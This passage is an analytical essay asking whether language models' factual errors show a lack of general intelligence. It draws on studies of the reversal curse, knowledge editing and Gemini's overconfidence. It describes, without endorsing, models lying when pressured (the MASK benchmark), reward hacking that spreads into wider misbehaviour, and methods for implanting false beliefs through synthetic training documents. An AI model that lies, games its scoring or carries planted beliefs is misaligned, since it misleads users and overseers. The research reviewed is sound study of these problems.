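The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for irrational thinking in people of adequate intelligence. He and Richard West told American students about a German car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. When other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, only 51% said Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam that correlates well with intelligence tests, showed this bias as much as students with lower scores.

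So a person's tendency to judge evidence by whose side it favours reveals very little about their intelligence, and a model's lean towards its developers' politics, which Liu complained about, may reveal equally little. Other failures of rationality are more informative. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long battery of tests of rational thinking, covering areas such as probability, scientific reasoning and resistance to superstition. Total scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Intelligence is a poor guide to some kinds of rationality but not to others, so the fact that clever people believe some foolish things doesn't show that foolish beliefs are never evidence against intelligence.

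### Ignorance counts in people

Intelligence tests provide the best evidence against dismissing factual errors. The Wechsler scales, among the most widely used tests for adults, include general-knowledge questions and a vocabulary test in which people define words. Both are among the better single indicators of general intelligence, and vocabulary is often the best. Vocabulary scores typically correlate at around 0.8 with the factor that all the subtests have in common.

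The usual explanation is that people learn most words without anybody defining them. They meet a word in several sentences and infer its meaning, and those who infer well learn more words from the same reading. A vocabulary test therefore measures the results of thousands of these inferences, but only if the people taking it have had similar opportunities to learn the words. This is why a test in English provides almost no evidence about the intelligence of someone who speaks only Korean.

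A correlation among people may disappear in a different population. Among schoolchildren, larger feet go with better reading because both increase with age, but foot size doesn't predict how well adults read. Knowledge indicates intelligence in people because human brains are roughly similar in size and no one can read more than a tiny fraction of what exists. Language models differ enormously in how much they can store, and their training data can contain more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. A small model may reason well but know few facts because it has little room for them, and a large one may know a rare word because it appeared hundreds of times in the training data. Researchers therefore need to test models directly to learn whether knowledge indicates general ability in them.

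These tests also don't distinguish giving a false answer from not knowing. On the Wechsler general-knowledge questions, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether people who invent answers are less intelligent than people who admit they don't know, and inventing answers is what people most often fault language models for.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

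Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and the word-list experiments and the swapped photographs support this. We excuse people partly because we believe they have a competence that one bad performance doesn't disprove, and a defender of AI models can fairly ask us to treat machines the same way.

Everyone fails to define some words, yet the number a person misses is still one of the best clues to their intelligence. The fact that people also make factual errors doesn't tell us how often they make them, on which questions, or what they do next.

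In May 2025, at Anthropic's first developer conference, its CEO, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans*. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he made the same claim about well-defined factual settings at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He offered no data for it. TechCrunch noted that most hallucination benchmarks compare models with one another rather than with people.

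Amodei was right that the answer depends on how one measures hallucination. Suppose a person and a model each face 100 factual questions. The person answers 20 correctly, gets 10 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 70. The model answers all 100, getting 70 right and 30 wrong. As a share of answers given, the person's error rate is 33% and the model's is 30%, so the model hallucinates slightly less. As a share of questions asked, the rates are 10% and 30%, so the model hallucinates three times as much. The model also answers 50 more questions correctly. All of these comparisons are accurate, so a company and its critics can each choose the one they prefer.

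### Different causes, similar mistakes

Marcus's main objection to the comparison with people is that a model's errors come from a different process. In one of his examples, ChatGPT described the actor Harry Shearer as English, although he was born in Los Angeles. Marcus argues that the model blended Shearer with other comedians and actors who often appear in similar text. A person who misremembers Shearer's birthplace at least has a record of him that they are misreading, and they can look up the answer.

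The contrast is weaker than it seems. In the word-list experiments, people recalled *sleep*, which was not on the list, because the listed words are associated with it. Roediger, McDermott and colleagues later compared 55 lists, some of which cause many more false memories than others. The best predictor was how strongly the listed words bring the missing word to mind in word-association tests. If picking a strong statistical associate instead of the truth showed a lack of intelligence, the students in these experiments would lack it too.

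Even where the processes differ, the difference counts against general intelligence only if it affects what the system can do. An airliner gets its thrust from engines and a bird from flapping its wings, but both can fly. The "surprising ways" Amodei mentioned could matter more than the mechanism. A colleague who is bad with dates but good with names is easy to work with, because everyone knows when to check. If a model's errors are scattered among easy and hard questions alike, its users have to check everything, and the model may also fail at long tasks in which one unnoticed error spoils the rest. That would be a reason to doubt its general ability, as it would be for a person who made the same pattern of errors.

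Loru and colleagues looked directly for a difference in process in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), the source of the finding about news outlets that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite. (Quattrociocchi co-wrote both papers.) They had six language models rate the reliability of news sites and compared the ratings with those of two expert services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. In a second part, models and nonexperts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content from a site, rating the site and explaining the rating. The models' ratings often agreed with the human ones, but the models appealed to different criteria. Loru and colleagues think the models relied heavily on associations between words. They also found political asymmetries in the ratings and a tendency to mistake the style of a reliable text for reliability.

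This is good evidence that two systems can reach the same answer in different ways, but weaker evidence of what the difference is. The study infers the process largely from the criteria and explanations that models and people gave, which may not describe how they actually reached their ratings. People can give reasons that don't explain their choices, as did those who praised earrings on a face they had rejected. It is also unclear whether a machine should copy how untrained people judge websites, since many of us trust a site because it looks professional.

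### Knowing when one doesn't know

Another rejoinder is that people make mistakes but usually have some idea when they might be wrong. There is solid evidence for this from the 1960s, when the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't answer, had them say whether they would recognise the answer. They then took a multiple-choice test and did much better on the questions whose answers they had expected to recognise. People can therefore judge whether they know something even when they can't recall it.

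People are not very good at judging whether their own answers are right. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely it was that they had picked the right one. When people said they were completely certain, they were wrong roughly one time in five, an error rate that would be widely criticized as hallucination in a language model.

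The most useful comparison gives people and models the same tasks and asks both to estimate how well they did. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025), by Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues, did this with predictions of American football games and Oscar winners, trivia questions and a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. People and models were similarly overconfident beforehand. After performing poorly, people generally lowered their estimates, but several models did not. In the sketching game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

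A person with normal memory would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it is stronger evidence against general intelligence than getting a birthday wrong or naming a former president as the current one. But these models were from 2023 and 2024, and they didn't all behave alike. ChatGPT identified about as many drawings as people did, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the others. All of them produce text by predicting tokens, so that process alone can't explain why Gemini failed to notice how badly it had done.

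## Are facts connected inside a language model?

Researchers can test whether facts are connected inside a language model by training it on an invented fact, or overwriting a true one, and then asking it about what should follow from the change. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes two possible outcomes. In the structured case, the model's answers to related questions agree with its answer about the fact. In the unstructured case, the model has memorised an isolated statement, so it can answer the original question correctly and still get related ones wrong.

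Whether a language model connects facts depends largely on whether they are in the prompt, where the model can read them, or only in its weights. Most of the gaps researchers have found involve facts that are only in the weights.

### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known gap is now historical. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. For facts that put the description first, as this one does, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts that put the name first, it scored 50.0% when given the name and zero when given the description. In the latter case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than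 a random one.

This happens because the network is trained to predict the next token. A sentence that starts with the title trains it to produce the name after the title, but not the title after the name.

Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. The researchers then took the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had produced and gave it only the parent's name. It named the child in 33% of the pairs, even with ten tries at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son. This result is less certain than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals.

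GPT-4 easily reversed a fact when it was in the prompt, so it could make the inference. People have a milder form of the same problem, as in Elga and Rayo's example of Jack and his neighbour's apartment number, but few would score zero after reading 30 versions of a sentence.

A fair test has to ask for something that follows from the original statement. "A whale is a mammal" doesn't imply that a mammal is a whale, so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse by pairs of inverse relations, such as "composed" and "was composed by", rather than by swapping the words around "is".

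Changing how models are trained can make them much better at reversing facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama, an ordinary next-token model, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reversal improved greatly. They also explain that more data alone won't fix the problem, because most facts come up so rarely that even the whole internet states many of them in only one direction.

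A model that can give a description from a name and the name from the description may have learned these as two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared three kinds of training on small models. Models given ordinary next-token training scored near 0% on reversed questions. Another kind of training hid words anywhere in a sentence, so the model sometimes had to supply the name from the description. With this training, one model scored 86% on invented celebrities and another scored 45%. Both scores fell to 0% when the training never hid the name.

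They then compared the network's internal activity as it retrieved a fact and its reverse. If the network stored a single fact that it could retrieve in both directions, the two patterns should have been unusually similar or related in some consistent way, but they were not. In one of the models, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. The classifier looked only for linear relations, so it could have missed a more complicated link. Unless there was such a link, the model seems to have stored each fact and its reverse separately, as a bilingual dictionary does with its French-English and English-French entries.

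### What happens when one fact changes

In a dictionary like that, someone who corrects one list can leave the mistake in the other. Researchers met the same problem in knowledge editing, which replaces a single fact by altering some of a model's weights. For example, a model edited to reflect the footballer Lionel Messi's 2023 move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami should also change its answers about the league he plays in and the country where he lives, but not about his date of birth.

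In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested three editing methods on models that are now obsolete, including GPT-2 and an early Llama. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions for which the model had already known the necessary facts. Average scores were still only 38% to 66%, and easy questions raised them, such as whether the new fact also holds under another name for the same person. On questions that combined the new fact with another one, the edited GPT-2 was right only 14% to 39% of the time, depending on the method and the type of question.

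The edited models often didn't go back to the old answer. In a sample of failures by Llama under one method, 20.5% of the answers were the old ones, 45% were some version of "unknown", and the rest were wrong or irrelevant. So the edit had usually changed the model's answers about related facts without making them consistent with the new fact.

Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. GPT-3, which was tested only in this way, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three sets of questions. The early Llama did much better with the fact in its prompt than with edited weights, which suggests that it had the related facts and could combine them with a new one.

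When editing one fact in a model leaves related facts unchanged, the editing method may be at fault, so the failure doesn't show that the facts in the weights are unconnected. Similarly, altering one arrival time in a railway timetable wouldn't change the times of the connecting trains, even if the planners had coordinated them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Even if a model has learned some way of revising its beliefs, they see no reason why training it briefly on one sentence would trigger that process.

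Hase and colleagues also point out that it is often unclear what should follow from an edit. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, would both be American, both Canadian, or both something else? If the Moon were made of cheese, did the Apollo astronauts bring back cheese and lie about it? To avoid this ambiguity, they generated sentences from a database, trained a small model on them from scratch, and calculated how an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would respond to each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones. This difference can't be due only to vague questions, but it could be due to the editing method.

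### Implanting a false belief

A better test is to teach the model the new fact in roughly the way it learned its old ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger and more recent model. For each fact, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another model turned this description into 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They say the model believes the fact if it uses the fact, defends it and represents it internally as it does true ones. This definition leaves open whether a language model has beliefs in Davidson's sense.

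To see whether the false fact carried over, they gave the model tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model usually answered as if the false fact were true, except when the fact was absurd. One model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The false facts also appeared in answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. A method that edited the weights directly, as in the earlier work, did badly on the same tests.

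This is much more connection than the reversal curse would suggest, but the model may not have inferred all of it. The original descriptions already included some implications of each false fact, and the documents repeated these in many contexts. A model trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Varied training text therefore seems to create many of the connections, and this may well be true of ordinary facts too. Travel guides, election reports and railway histories that mention Canberra give a model more varied examples of the fact than the same sentence repeated a thousand times.

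### Challenging the belief

The researchers then tried to get the models to reject the false facts. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the mistake in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, and some models urged the second model to accept the false fact. When the researchers put the false fact in the prompt instead, the model answered in line with it at first but often dropped it when challenged.

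A model can use a false claim in one setting and reject it in another. One model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were similarly divided.

### Does it look true inside the network?

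A model might learn to assert a falsehood and still represent it as false. Slocum and colleagues checked this with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Only the most absurd falsehoods regularly failed this test.

They also tried a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model, which looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine truths. Its success depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

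| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
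| A contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe may have detected a difference in wording rather than disbelief, since the invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

### When the new fact conflicts with old ones

The more a false fact conflicted with what the model had already learned, the harder it was to implant. The probability the model gave to the false answer before being trained on the false fact was a good predictor of success on most of the tests. Absurd facts also needed more documents, with more variety among them. For one absurd fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, while keeping the amount of training the same, reduced the share of answers that reflected the false belief from 80% to 50%.

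This result fits the "web of belief", an idea from the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian that Hase and colleagues cite. Beliefs in the middle of the web support many others and are harder to give up than those at the edge. If a model's facts were unconnected, the law of gravity should be no harder to replace than a golfer's career move. But training texts also repeat central facts most often, and repetition alone could make them hard to replace. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare facts that appear equally often but support different numbers of other facts.

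Another result counts against the idea that a model weighs new information as it learns. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened only the most absurd beliefs. Yet when they showed a model these documents and asked whether to trust them, it easily recognised them as false. So a model can judge a text's source when it reads the text in a prompt, but learn from the same text in training with little regard for its source. ChatGPT made the opposite error in its answers about Greenland, rejecting true reports in the prompt.

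### How deep does an implanted belief go?

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new facts without citing the prompt in 86% of answers, compared with 9% for the original model. The rise is partly due to the model no longer citing the prompt, since the original model also went along with many of the false facts but said where it had got them, which the researchers counted as a failure. When a user pushed back, the new model gave in more often than models trained on a single false fact with Slocum and colleagues'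 method.

A false fact can affect the answers to questions about other facts. In one test, the prompt included the false claims that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the question was which North American capital is the highest. To answer as if the claims were true, the model has to combine them with what it knows about mountains and other capitals.

Training on a single false fact also made models much worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether various things were real, such as Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, and an invented river. Yet all the models scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. A model can therefore take on a false belief and become worse at judging what exists without scoring much lower on such tests.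 The tests may have contained few questions that depended on the false fact, so the scores don't show that the damage would be harmless in other tasks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a more troubling gap. It studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before any test can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated situations, perhaps because their training texts associate cheating with bad character. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then passed belief tests like those of Slocum and colleagues, including a debate.

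If the new belief had displaced the old association, learning to cheat should no longer have led to wider misbehaviour, but it led to more. On a scale from 0 to 1, these models scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour after they learned to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. Models trained on them and then taught to cheat gave more answers that reflected this preference. In this experiment, adding a connection was easier than removing one. The study covers one model and one set of programming tasks, and whether cheating is acceptable isn't purely a matter of fact. It still shows that a model can give all the right answers about a belief while an older, conflicting association affects what it learns.

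### Good routes from a bad map

A map is also a set of connected facts, since each street on it constrains the others. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks of the kind used in language models would form one. They trained the networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan but never showed them a map. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced a list of turns, nearly all of which were legal.

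The researchers then checked whether the routes were consistent with each other. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same onward directions, while routes that end at different corners should differ in some of them. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers drew the map that the directions implied, it included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others at impossible angles. These faults mattered when the networks faced unexpected detours. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, a network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route about two thirds of the time, down from almost always. A network trained on random wandering coped better and had a more accurate map, probably because it had seen more of the streets.

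The taxi network's inaccurate map hardly showed in its output until there were detours, so counting its errors before then would have missed the problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The theorem covers agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, and the network could handle only uninterrupted journeys.

However, failure does not always mean that the map is bad. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. In Yetman's account, a state inside a system represents something if it carries information the system can use, using that information makes the system's behaviour robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Robust behaviour can include reliable failure, as in the Toronto example. By contrast,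 a small change in circumstances was enough to disrupt the taxi network's behaviour.

In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on them. The predicted forces were wrong. The formula that best described them was not Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned patterns in the orbits without learning the simple law that produces them, much like the astronomers who followed Ptolemy.

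Both studies used small networks trained on a single kind of data. A large language model has been trained on many statements of Newton's law and can apply it, so its knowledge of gravity is probably better connected than this network's. But the studies show that a network can perform almost perfectly on familiar tasks even when its underlying model is incoherent, and that a tester has to change the circumstances to detect this.

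### Combining facts learned separately

The most direct way to test whether facts are connected inside a model is to ask a question that requires combining them. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models invented facts in separate documents. One document might name a person's spouse, and another might give the spouse's birthplace. They then asked where the person's spouse was born. Models that had to answer immediately did no better than chance, although they had learned both facts. They usually succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step.

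Later work showed that the gap is narrower for facts from a model's original training. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer without writing anything first. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of these two-step questions correctly, and about a third of the three-step ones. GPT-4, from 2023, got about 10% of the two-step questions right. On four-step questions, all the models were close to chance.

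Written reasoning helps because it moves facts from the weights into the text, where models have always been better at combining them. Once a model has written that Tesla died at 86, it only has to name element 86. Reasoning can even help when a model can recall a fact in only one direction. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall each one's mother, though this works only if the list includes Tom Cruise.

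Reasoning is less dependable at exposing a falsehood. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that had learned implausible edits, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. Some used the new fact correctly when they answered immediately, but when they reasoned first, they recalled it, dismissed it as "fictional" and went back to what they had originally learned. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it tests whether the edit took hold, but it is the response to a contradiction that the argument from coherence requires.

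Slocum and colleagues saw much less of this. They implanted false facts in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and prompted it to think critically and look for contradictions. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference, and the model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it gave 350°F as the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The two results probably differ because one falsehood had much more support than the other. A bare claim that the Japanese speak Swedish conflicts with almost everything a model has learned about Japan, whereas 40,000 documents supporting the 450°F claim supply reasons, experts and studies for the model to cite. A model can reason only from the facts it recalls, so if most of them come from the same false story, more reasoning will tend to confirm it.

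### Which connections models have, and which they lack

A language model's facts are partly connected. A fact that the model has encountered in many settings affects its answers in other languages, its work on practical tasks and its estimates of things several steps of reasoning away. A model's choices can also be consistent with its statements. A model that gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds is inconsistent, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that such mismatches are much rarer in the most capable models. The same study finds that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it deliberates, so some of this consistency may arise while the model works out an answer.

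Ordinary training doesn't reliably update a model's other knowledge when the model learns a new fact. A model can learn a fact without learning its reverse, keep a conclusion after losing its premise, or absorb a claim from a document even though it would recognise the claim as false if asked. This is a problem for the fourth step of the argument from coherence, under which isolated or contradictory claims show a lack of general intelligence. The same model can have well-connected knowledge of one subject and isolated facts about another. It can often connect the isolated facts when they appear in a conversation, though the connection usually lasts only until the conversation ends.

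## Does a false answer show that the model lacks the knowledge or the ability?

A model can have the right information and still give a false answer because it doesn't use that information. Anyone who saw only the physics answers from Slocum and colleagues' model would have concluded that it didn't know how gravity works, but it could reject the false law of gravity in another setting.

### Competence and performance

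In 1965, Noam Chomsky separated linguistic competence from performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines competence as a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. The standard example is a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which is grammatical (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, the mouse died), although most people struggle to follow it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that linguists attribute this difficulty to working memory rather than ignorance of grammar because it grows with each level of nesting and changes if the innermost noun becomes a pronoun. "John ate apple the", by contrast, is ungrammatical.

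The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines in 2020. According to the summary in *Just aware enough* (2026), he argued that a fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for the constraints on each machine's performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add that a system can perform well without competence, like a student who cheats, or perform badly despite having it, like a nervous student who knows the material. To avoid assuming that a model "knows" things as people do, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

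They complain that researchers apply the distinction to models in one direction only. Someone asks whether a model had memorised a correct answer, but few people ask whether the test kept it from answering correctly when it gets something wrong. In one study that they discuss, people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

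Philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, whose definition *Just aware enough* also reports, say that a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". This excludes successes that come from luck, memorising or gaming the test. On this account, a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across many similar test items, because a single failure may come from randomness, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

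The words "suitable" and "tries" in the definition are hard to apply. A model can state a falsehood because the conditions were unsuitable or because its training gave it an aim other than telling the truth, and neither means that it lacks the ability.

### Guessing for points

In *Why language models hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. The dates were in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training.

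In the first stage of training, a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The paper proves a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Errors would appear even if every sentence in the data were true.

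The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers try to do well on discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else 0, a model that is 10% sure of a date earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

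Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model's confidence is *c* and a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering earns on average

*c − k(1 − c)*

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3, it pays to answer only above 75% confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The model that was 10% sure would now lose 2.6 points on average by guessing.

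DeepSeek-V3 did not have Kalai's birthday, or at least could not produce it. Its false answer is weaker evidence that it cannot tell what it knows from what it is making up. A model with that ability might guess anyway, because its training rewarded guessing.

The paper's own example is awkward, though, because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, and the model guessed anyway. Either its habit of guessing overrode the instruction, or it could not tell that it was guessing. An evaluator could test this by asking the same questions with different penalties for wrong answers. If the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and abstains on the questions it would have got wrong, it could already tell when it was guessing. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and say only that existing models may or may not have it.

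### Imitating someone who knows

Exams are probably not the full explanation, because models also invent things when nobody is grading them. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), from the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers a model drafting a legal brief. Lawyers cite real cases in their briefs, and none of them writes in the middle of one, "I don't actually know the relevant case law, sorry." Training on text prediction rewards a model for producing text that resembles real briefs. When the model doesn't know the precedents, an invented case with a plausible name, court and page number is a much closer match than an admission of ignorance.

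This also explains why asking the model to admit ignorance may not help. The model then imitates a lawyer who would admit to not knowing a precedent, but the lawyer in the text knows the precedents and so has no ignorance to admit.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training reinforced text that sounds like a lawyer's, not that the model wants to sound like a lawyer. They call the machinery that resulted "anyone's guess". They also don't think this explanation fully excuses the errors. Building a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with very few errors, and a system that makes things up and can't notice or doesn't care will struggle with such work, whatever the cause.

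One invented citation in their sample illustrates the limits of imitation. It places a 2005 case in volume 115 of a series of court reports. The volumes appear in order, and a real case on the same page, from 1999, is in volume 165, so the citation has the right form but an impossible date. A model that produced it would have copied how citations look without using the fact that volumes appear in order, which is a failure to connect facts as well as a gap in knowledge. If the same model spotted the problem when asked to check the citation, the imitation account would be much more plausible.

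### Pressed to lie

Sometimes a model states a falsehood because someone has pushed it to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates this from ignorance. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test then has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, for example writing a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass.
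2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same claim three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model counts as having no belief.
3. Another model extracts the claim from each answer, and software compares them.

A model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief contradicts the facts. A model with a false belief could therefore lie and tell the truth by accident. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and any prompt that offers "new evidence", since such a prompt might change the model's belief rather than pressure the model to hide it.

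The researchers tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was openly honest more than 46% of the time. Answers that were neither honest nor lies were evasive or came from models without a consistent belief. The most capable models nevertheless got more than 70% of the claims right when they were not under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about its earlier statement outside the scenario, its replies matched the benchmark's label of "lie" or "honest" in 83.6% of cases.

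"Lie" may be too strong a word for some of this. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that the prompts are adversarial and that deception still needs to be separated from obedience and role-play. The benchmark writes the intent to mislead into its scenarios and doesn't test whether the model has that intent. This hardly matters for the question of ability, because the model gave a different answer when asked neutrally, whether it was deceiving someone or playing a part. A capable system and an incapable one would both write the false press statement if they followed instructions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

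The lie rates of 2025 are already out of date for the best models. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, the top honesty scores in October 2026 were about 96%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because evasive answers and cases where no belief was found count as honest, and together these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. Other models remain far behind. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the model it examines and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researcher who did the replication ran seven newer models and found that accuracy still rose with computing power. Most of the seven followed the old downward trend in honesty, but two were much more honest than it predicted. How often a model lies under pressure seems to depend a good deal on what its developers trained it to do.

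The best evidence that these models had the knowledge comes from changing them slightly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shifted the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B in a direction associated with honesty while it answered. This raised its honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) edited selected weights in a small Llama model, which raised its correct answers from 32% to 92% on 100 questions that came with an instruction to lie. The researchers had not used any of these questions to select the weights, so the edit can't have taught the model the answers. The unedited model made clear false claims 68.4% of the time, the edited model 8.3%, and a control model with a similar-sized edit to random weights 66.5%.

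### Trained denials

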